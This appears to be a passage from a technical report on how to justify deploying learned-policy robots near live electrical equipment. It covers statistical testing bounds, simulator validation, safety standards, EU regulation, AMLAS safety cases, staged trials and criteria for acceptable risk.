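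### What the 80,000 live-line tasks can show

Gasgoo reports 80,000 live-line tasks for Yijiahe's robots. If those tasks were independent and none involved a dangerous failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about one in 27,000 tasks. At half an hour per task, that is 7.5 failures in 100,000 hours, still too many for the lowest safety integrity level of IEC 61508.

But the total comes without a count of failures or interventions. With ten dangerous failures, the bound would be one in 4,700 tasks. Uncounted interventions could change the estimate more. Suppose operators corrected the arm on 1% of tasks, and one correction in 20 prevented a dangerous contact. The record would show no accidents, but without the operators there would have been 40, or one in every 2,000 tasks.

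To state a failure rate for the robots themselves, Yijiahe would have to publish the number of dangerous failures and near misses, every time a person took over or corrected a movement, and the model and software version used for each task. That record would be useful evidence about those versions, but weaker evidence about their successor, the Z200Pro.

### Counting evidence from before the test

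Assessors usually know something about a robot before this testing begins. They may have verified its shield or tested its sensors. Bayesian statistics combines such prior confidence with test results, but the answer can depend heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes a cautious method that requires only the assessor's confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. The method then finds the least favorable prior consistent with that confidence.

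After n clean trials, the confidence that the rate is at most p is then at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ ]

In this worst case, the robot either just meets the goal ε or is just worse than the required rate p. For 95% confidence, the amount of testing is approximately

n = ln[ 19(1 − θ)/θ ] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues applied this to driverless cars. A RAND study had calculated that the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. In their analysis, an assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million miles without a death, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

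The same formula gives the following hours for a robot that must have fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, with a goal 100 times stricter:

| Prior confidence that the robot meets the goal | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 million |
| 50% | 3.0 million |
| 90% | 0.75 million |
| 95% | none |

The last row shows how much the prior contributes. An assessor who starts at 95% already has the confidence that the test was supposed to provide. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on simple safety subsystems that don't use learning, and on how often similar systems, verified in similar ways, turned out to be as good as expected. Maintenance robots have no published track record of that kind.

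Earlier operation can also count toward a new version or site if there are good reasons to think the change made nothing worse. In the car example, suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version still needs 19 million miles of its own. At 80% confidence, it needs 170 million, because the remaining doubt about the update outweighs the old record.

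In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) considered an unchanged car moving from winter to summer driving. With 90% confidence that summer was no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones. A utility moving a robot to a new substation could make a similar argument if it had evidence that the new site has no more undocumented supplies or damaged parts than the old one.

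### Searching for failures

Testers can search for dangerous cases instead of waiting for them to occur. *StressDream* (2026) takes a video model that predicts what a robot's cameras would see and steers it toward bad outcomes. It predicted failure for some runs that had succeeded, but those predictions weren't necessarily wrong, because a risky movement can succeed by luck. This kind of search finds failures for developers to fix, but it can't show how often the robot fails, because the cases are deliberately unrepresentative. If the search finds no failures, the robot may be safe, or it may have missed the dangerous cases.

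Importance sampling corrects for the unrepresentative choice. Testers run dangerous situations more often than they occur in practice, then give each result a weight:

w = (how often the situation occurs in practice) / (how often it occurs in the test)

Suppose jobs in cramped cabinets account for 1% of real jobs. A tester simulates 10,000 jobs, drawing half only from cramped cabinets and half from the normal mix. Cramped-cabinet jobs then make up 50.5% of the test, so each one gets a weight of 0.01/0.505, or about 0.02. If five cramped-cabinet jobs end in dangerous contact and no other jobs do, the estimated rate is 5 × 0.02/10,000, or one in 100,000. At that rate, a tester using ordinary sampling would need to simulate 100,000 jobs, on average, to find one failure.

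The weighted estimate is efficient, but guaranteeing an upper limit on the failure rate takes more tests. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, point out that the usual bounds for counts of failures don't apply to weighted results, and derive a replacement. In a simulated car-braking problem, their bound approached the true failure rate faster than the ordinary one. But in the cabinet example, their bound gives an upper limit of about 1 in 600, while 10,000 ordinary jobs without a failure would give 1 in 3,300. Most of the difference comes from a term that allows for failures the test could have missed in the ordinary cabinets, which have the largest weights.

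The method also requires testers to know how often each situation occurs in practice and to have a simulator that labels failures correctly. Nobody has published how often cabinets contain an undocumented supply. If the true frequency were ten times the assumed one, the estimated contribution of those cabinets to the failure rate would be ten times too low.

### Checking a simulator against real runs

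Simulated jobs are cheap, but simulators make errors. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct for these by running some jobs both ways. In its simplest form, their estimate is

average of (real score − simulated score) over the paired jobs + average score over the extra simulated jobs

If the real robot scores 0.70 on the paired jobs and the simulator gives 0.80, the correction is −0.10. An average of 0.78 on the extra simulations then becomes 0.68.

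The team tested policies that picked up toy kitchen items, using 60 paired evaluations and hundreds of extra simulations. For one policy, real and simulated scores correlated at 0.72, and 700 extra simulations narrowed the confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. By the paper's measure of hardware savings, real trials alone would have needed over 25% more effort to match that precision. For a second policy, π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20%. When the team tested π0 only from easier starting positions, both the correlation and the saving disappeared.

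Those scores measured how much of the task the robot completed. Dangerous failures are a harder case, because the paired runs will probably contain none. Let d be the probability that the real robot fails dangerously on a job where the simulated one doesn't. Then

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + d

Millions of simulations can make the first term very small. But if real and simulated outcomes agree on all n paired jobs, the statistical bound on d is again about 3/n. With 60 pairs it is 5%, however many simulations the team adds. To claim a smaller d, engineers need other evidence that the simulator is accurate, such as measurements of the physics behind each known hazard.

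### Testing the safeguards separately

Engineers can also test the policy and the shield separately. About 300 jobs with no attempt at a dangerous contact would show that the policy attempts one on at most 1% of jobs, and about 3,000 provoked attempts, all blocked, would show that the shield misses at most one in 1,000. If the two fail independently, the combined failure rate is at most one in 100,000, at about 90% confidence, after about 3,300 trials instead of 300,000.

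Butler and Finelli criticized this kind of reasoning because experiments cannot show that failures are independent when they are this rare. On the contactor job, a missing supply would defeat both the policy and the shield, and neither set of trials would reveal it. Showing that such shared faults affect fewer than one job in 100,000 would take another 300,000 jobs at representative sites.

A voltage probe that works without the drawings is easier to test. A test rig that touched the probe to a live terminal every five seconds would complete three million trials in about six months. If the probe detected the voltage every time, that would show that it misses at most one live terminal in a million under the rig's conditions. Those conditions would have to include dirty terminals, worn tips and the awkward angles of a robot arm's approach.

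## What would justify letting such a robot work where people are exposed?

An employer could justify letting the robot work where people are exposed by making a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the robot is acceptably safe for one kind of job in one kind of place. As of December 2026, no published standard gives an accepted way to approve a large learned policy that people depend on for protection. The most practical alternative is to protect people with conventional safeguards, design those safeguards as if the policy were always about to do something dangerous, and let people come closer only as evidence of the robot's safety builds up.

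### Which standards apply

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. The previous edition required performance level d, or fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, for safety functions in general. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of the committees involved, explains that the new edition sets a default level for each function. The default is still level d for a protective stop, which halts the robot when a scanner or gate detects someone, and for the reduced-speed mode, which limits the robot to 25 centimeters per second. For an emergency stop, the default is level c, which is less strict. Designers may choose other levels if they do a fuller risk assessment.

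The standard also limits how hard a robot may press on a person. Those limits don't protect the person if the arm is touching a live conductor, because then even light contact can kill.

Existing safety standards leave a gap for robots that walk. According to a proposal published by MTA, a British manufacturing trade association, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around, and the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that must balance. A balancing robot may fall over when it loses power, so cutting the power isn't a safe way to stop it. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, numbered 25785-1, is meant to fill the gap but is still a committee draft. It does not cover hazards from strong magnetic fields, use in nuclear environments, or robots whose travel a person controls entirely, which includes some of today's machines.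 In the United States, a 2026 addition to the R15.08 standard for mobile robots, listed by ANSI, sets out the responsibilities of the company using them.

In China, the Electrotechnical Society's rules for 0.4-kilovolt lines, described earlier, are only a professional society's draft for low-voltage work. The trade site Robot Today reports that China also has a national standard for humanoids, HEIS 2026, which certifies the robot's intelligence, while North American practice certifies the workspace. Certifying a robot's intelligence wouldn't show that its arm stays a safe distance from a live conductor.

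Nuclear sites have their own regulators. In a joint 2024 paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, the Canadian, British and American regulators say that the scrutiny an AI system needs depends on its autonomy and the consequences of its failure. The paper offers principles but does not create an approval procedure.

### What European law will require

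The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from January 20, 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It covers manufacturers who sell machines and also companies that build machines for their own use, so a utility that made its own robots would have to comply. Several of its requirements bear directly on learned robots:

- A robot with "self-evolving behaviour" that works with some autonomy may not act outside its defined task and movement space.
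- People must be able to correct such a robot at all times to keep it safe.
- Neither the robot nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the robot is learning.
- A loss of power or network connection must not make a machine drop what it is holding.

These requirements are mandatory, but if current technology can't meet one of them, the manufacturer has to come as close as possible to meeting it. The regulation also adds a requirement for mobile machinery that could touch live overhead lines. A live-line robot is designed to touch them, so its manufacturer would have to show that the contact can't injure anyone.

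The regulation requires an outside body to assess safety functions that use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". Intertek (2025), a certification company, points out that the regulation doesn't define this term. It might cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or also networks whose parameters no longer change. Most learned robot policies are of the second kind, so the narrower reading would exclude them.

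The EU's AI Act has separate requirements for high-risk systems, and whether an AI safety component in a product counts as high-risk depends partly on whether the product needs an outside assessment. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus (Council of the EU, 2026) removed machinery from most of the Act's direct requirements to avoid overlap. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from the German occupational safety body KAN, reports that the change was contentious and that the amendment appeared in the EU's official journal on July 24, 2026. The Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation by August 2, 2028 (*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*).

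For about 18 months, the Machinery Regulation may apply without those additions. EUROGIP, a French occupational safety organization, notes that the regulation's general safety requirements apply in full during this period, but that no harmonized standards on AI exist under it yet. Manufacturers who follow a harmonized standard, meaning one the EU recognizes, can presume that their machine meets the requirements it covers. The EU recognized the new ISO 10218 in September 2026, but under the old directive. According to draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), the Commission was still analyzing in April which standards to recognize again under the new regulation.

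Official guidance is incomplete too. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that on November 5, 2026, the expert group approved chapters on control systems and live overhead lines, but the editors had not yet agreed on the guidance for AI safety functions.

### Where a learned policy has no accepted route

The most detailed international guidance on AI in safety functions is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical edition, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report sorts AI components into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I, which can include a simple formula whose parameters an engineer set by hand. Class II needs additional methods. For Class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk sufficiently.

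The report places deep learning models in Class II or III. A small safety module like FEARL's might qualify for Class II if an exact verifier had proved that it follows its rules. A vision-language-action model almost certainly belongs in Class III, because current tools can't verify one.

What matters next is how the robot uses the component. The examples in this table apply the report's levels to maintenance robots.

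| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Part of the safety-related system | A network that decides when to stop the arm |
| B | Used only to develop that system | A tool that designs the shield's rules |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A policy whose mistakes make the shield act more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A policy fully separated from the safeguards |

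The report identifies no sufficient methods for a Class III component at levels A, B or C. At level D, engineers can apply ordinary safety standards to components of any class.

A learned policy with a shield fits the report's example of level C, which is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. The shield has to act more or less often as the policy's error rate changes. A developer could still argue for level D by designing the shield as if the policy chose the most dangerous available action at every step, so that the error rate would not affect the argument. The shield would also need its own sensors, processor and power supply. Several of the shields described earlier use a vision-language model or another trained network to locate obstacles or judge actions. If people depend on such a shield, the network is part of the safety function, at level A.

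ISO and IEC are still preparing a successor, TS 22440, that will set requirements. The specification will cover, among other subjects, conventional safety functions that protect people from a system using AI, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project summary from DIN, the German standards body. The comment period on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains worked examples, closed in April 2026.

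Companies are starting to seek certification for parts of their robots. Robotics 24/7's *Automate 2026* (2026) reports that Agility, which makes a warehouse humanoid, and the chip company NVIDIA will prepare the robot's safety-related software and AI components for third-party certification against standards including IEC 61508 and TR 5469. The work focuses on detecting people, a much narrower function than choosing the robot's movements.

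### Safety cases and AMLAS

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this robot is acceptably safe for this job", and states the limits within which the claim holds. The developer divides the claim into smaller ones, usually one for each hazard, until evidence can support each one directly. A good case also lists its defeaters, the facts that would make a step in the argument fail.

Safety cases can give false assurance. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway", treated the case as paperwork, and missed the danger. An assessor who is independent of the developer, and whose job is to look for defeaters (reasons the safety argument might be wrong), reduces this risk.

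AMLAS is a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learning component. Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published it in 2021 as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*. Suppose a network finds the exposed terminals in a camera image, so that a voltage probe can test each one. AMLAS would divide the work into six stages:

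1. **Scope.** The developer states what the network does and which of the robot's safety requirements depend on it. Here, the gripper may touch only terminals that the probe has tested.
2. **Requirements.** Engineers turn this into measurable targets, such as finding every exposed terminal to within 1 centimeter in dim light, with dust and with wires in the way.
3. **Data.** The team shows that its images cover those conditions and have correct labels, and keeps separate sets for training and verification.
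4. **Training.** Developers justify the type of network and the training method, and test the result on images not used for training.
5. **Verification.** People independent of the developers test the network against the requirements, using images the developers have never seen.
6. **Deployment.** The team tests the network inside the robot and shows how the robot will detect wrong outputs or conditions outside the stated range.

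Each stage produces evidence and an argument that the evidence is good enough. But the method starts from the robot's safety requirements. If nobody realized that a panel could have a second power supply, a robot with a perfect AMLAS argument could still touch a live wire. Hawkins and colleagues also wrote the guidance mainly for supervised learning, in which every training example is labeled with a correct answer. A policy trained by trial and error has no such labels, and its own actions determine which images it sees next.

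### A safety case for one job

Take a simplified version of the contactor job. The claim is that while the robot replaces contactors at one plant, it causes fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours of work. The claim holds only within these limits:

- The robot works on 300 listed panels of 480 volts, which electricians have surveyed for every supply.
- An electrician isolates, locks and tests the panel, then puts a coded tag on the failed contactor.
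- Nobody is inside the fenced area while the arm has power.
- The arm moves no faster than 25 centimeters per second and uses one approved gripper and one software version.

| Hazard | Argument | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply missing from the list | An independent probe tests each terminal before the gripper can reach it | Tests on live terminals, including dirty and awkwardly placed ones | A supply that comes on after the test |
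| Charged capacitor | A fixed device discharges it, and the probe confirms this | Discharge times measured on every type of panel | A probe that responds only to alternating current |
| Arm strikes a person | Opening the gate stops the arm | Component failure records and measured stopping times | Someone still inside when the gate closes |
| Robot drops a part | The gripper stays closed without power | Power cuts while holding the heaviest part | A worn gripper |
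| Wrong contactor removed | The robot must scan the tag before it starts | Trials with missing and misplaced tags | An electrician who tags the wrong one |
| Panel left unsafe | An electrician inspects it before removing the last lock | Drills in which the robot stops at each step | A loose wire hidden from view |

The policy doesn't appear in the table because no argument depends on it behaving well, which makes the evidence much easier to collect. At half an hour per job, the claim allows one dangerous failure in 2 million jobs. Suppose the developer allots a tenth of that to supplies the survey missed, and assumes that one panel in 100 still has a live terminal for this reason. Even if the policy reaches for that terminal every time, the probe can miss one live terminal in 200,000 without exceeding that share. To show this with 95% confidence, the test rig described in the previous section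 would need to run 600,000 trials without a miss, which would take about five weeks.

The assumption about the survey needs its own evidence. If a second team surveyed all 300 panels and found nothing the first had missed, that would support the assumption, unless both teams had relied on the same wrong drawings.

### Four stages of exposure

A developer can test the safety case in stages, starting where a mistake can't hurt anyone. The job counts below are illustrative.

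| Stage | Evidence needed to enter | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| De-energized mock-up | Simulations of every listed hazard, and measured stopping distances | The gripper touches a terminal marked as live |
| Live equipment, nobody near | 300 mock-up jobs on at least 60 panel layouts without such a contact, and a way to cut the power remotely | Any unplanned live contact, or a stuck robot that nobody can free without approaching live parts |
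| People behind a barrier | 3,000 jobs beside live equipment without a dangerous contact, and tests showing that the barrier protects against an arc | The gate fails to stop the arm, or a supervisor responds too late |
| People in the same space | Tests with dummy hands reaching in from every side, and an independent review of the whole case | Any unplanned contact with a person, an unexpected start, or too small a separation |

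In the mock-up, technicians can put a harmless low voltage on the terminals that would be live, so a recorder registers every contact. They should also cause faults by freezing a camera, cutting the network connection or supplying a wrong drawing.

By the arithmetic in the previous section, 3,000 clean jobs show only that dangerous contacts occur in at most about 0.1% of jobs, which is far weaker than the claim of one in 2 million. The jobs are mainly useful for testing the assumptions of the safety case, for example by revealing a kind of terminal that the probe can't reach.

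A stop should apply to every robot running the same version, because they all have the same fault. The job should go back at least one stage until engineers have explained the failure. If their fix changes something that earlier tests depended on, they have to repeat those tests.

Many jobs never need to reach the last stage. An employer that can keep people behind a barrier gains little by removing it, and without it the robot would have to stop whenever someone came close.

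Field trials also need legal permission. The Machinery Regulation exempts machines designed for research and used temporarily in laboratories. This exemption could cover tests on a mock-up but not a trial at a working substation. Under the Digital Omnibus, EU countries may allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in machinery if they first adopt detailed rules and notify the Commission.

### Changes after approval

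The European Union regulation counts a change as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require new guards or protective devices that alter the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong. New policy parameters could therefore make a robot behave worse without meeting the definition. However, manufacturers must consider any intended learning in their original risk assessment.

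TR 5469 warns that continuous learning undermines earlier verification, because the component's behavior gradually moves away from what engineers tested. The report allows learning during operation only at level D.

Gao and colleagues require developers to validate new parameters before releasing them, and they treat activation on a robot as a separate step. Between release and activation, an employer could run the new policy in the background, where it computes actions without moving the arm, and record how often the shield would have rejected them. This test can't show how the new policy would handle situations created by its own mistakes, because the old policy still controls the arm.

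The amount of retesting after a change should depend on which evidence the change affects. In the contactor case, retraining the policy doesn't affect the argument about missing supplies, because that argument assumes the worst possible policy. Fitting a gripper 5 centimeters longer changes no software, but it could invalidate the clearances, the stopping distances and the position of the probe.

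### Incident reports and supervisors

The requirements that the Commission must add by 2028 include monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until then, the Machinery Regulation requires the robot to log its safety software versions for five years and, if its behavior is self-evolving, to keep data on its safety-related decisions for one year. Manufacturers keep these records to show an authority, on request, that the machine complies, so other companies with the same robot may never learn of a near miss. Existing accident data are also hard to combine. According to the Machinery Expert Group minutes, incompatible data structures had ruled out the use of one injury database.

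An employer can require more in its contract with the manufacturer. The most useful events to report are those in which only the last safeguard prevented harm, such as when a probe found voltage on a terminal everyone believed was dead. Each report should state the software version, the site conditions and the action the robot was attempting. The manufacturer should pass the report on to every site that uses that version.

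Supervisors are often the weakest part of the plan, because it is hard to stay attentive while watching a reliable machine. In Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, people watched a clock hand for rare double jumps and missed more of them after the first half hour. The Machinery Regulation directs manufacturers to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. A safety case that depends on a supervisor noticing the robot drift slowly toward a conductor would conflict with that principle.

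The limits of use should also state how many robots each supervisor can oversee. Suppose each robot needs its supervisor 2% of the time, independently of the others. When one of five robots calls for help, there is an 8% chance that another already needs it. With 20 robots, the chance is 32%. A network fault could make all of them call at once. The fallback action therefore has to stay safe for as long as the robot might wait, and the employer should measure that wait before people work nearby.

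### Safer than an electrician, or safe enough for a bystander?

Even a complete safety case needs a criterion for how much risk is acceptable. TR 5469 lists four without recommending one. Two are comparative. GAMAB, a French principle, requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces, and a positive risk balance requires the new system to prevent more harm than it causes. The third, minimum endogenous mortality, is absolute and lets a new technology add only a small amount to the death rate of the healthiest age group. The fourth, ALARP, requires companies to reduce a risk until any further reduction would cost far more than it is worth.

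Britain's Health and Safety Executive combines ALARP with absolute limits. It regards a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 as the limit for workers and 1 in 10,000 as the limit for the public. It considers a yearly risk below about 1 in a million broadly acceptable.

The case for a comparative standard is that electricians are at risk now. Suppose a utility's crews do 200,000 live jobs a year and one worker dies per 100,000 jobs, or two a year. A robot that caused half as many deaths would save one life a year. Waiting three years for a much better robot would therefore mean three more deaths than using the first one in the meantime. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND study of driverless cars, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves similarly found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would, in most of their scenarios, save more lives than waiting for nearly perfect ones.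 An absolute standard can also require more of a robot than any human crew could achieve.

The case for an absolute standard is that the robot may move risk to other people even as it reduces total deaths. Suppose the one remaining death a year falls on the 5,000 people who live or work beside the lines. Their yearly risk is 1 in 5,000, twice the British limit for the public, even though total deaths have halved. Electricians have training, protective equipment and pay for taking the risk, while passers-by have none of these and gain nothing from the robot beyond the electricity everyone receives. If the same one death a year were spread over a million people, each person's risk would be at the level the British regulator considers broadly acceptable, so total deaths alone can't show whether the risk is acceptable.

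A comparative standard may be just as hard to prove. To show that the robot causes fewer than one death per 100,000 jobs, a utility relying on testing alone would need about 300,000 jobs without a death. It would also need to know how often its crews die doing the same job, and most utilities have too few deaths to calculate that rate reliably.

The argument from delay depends on what the robot replaces. If the crew can switch the power off, the robot should be compared with de-energized work, which is safer than having either a person or a robot work on a live circuit. The Machinery Regulation likewise requires manufacturers to eliminate hazards, where possible, before they add protection. If the power must stay on, a remotely controlled robot can already move the electrician away from the line, so few electricians die because of a wait for better evidence about a learned policy. More die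 where trained operators are scarce, or where remote control is too slow or imprecise and people still do the work by hand.

Both standards are useful because they protect different people. Electricians who would otherwise do the job can reasonably accept a robot that is clearly safer for them, especially if they help decide whether to use it. The employer should keep each bystander's risk within an absolute limit, however many electricians the robot protects. A robot that works beside live equipment with nobody nearby could meet both standards fairly soon, but one that shares a space with bystanders would need much stronger evidence.
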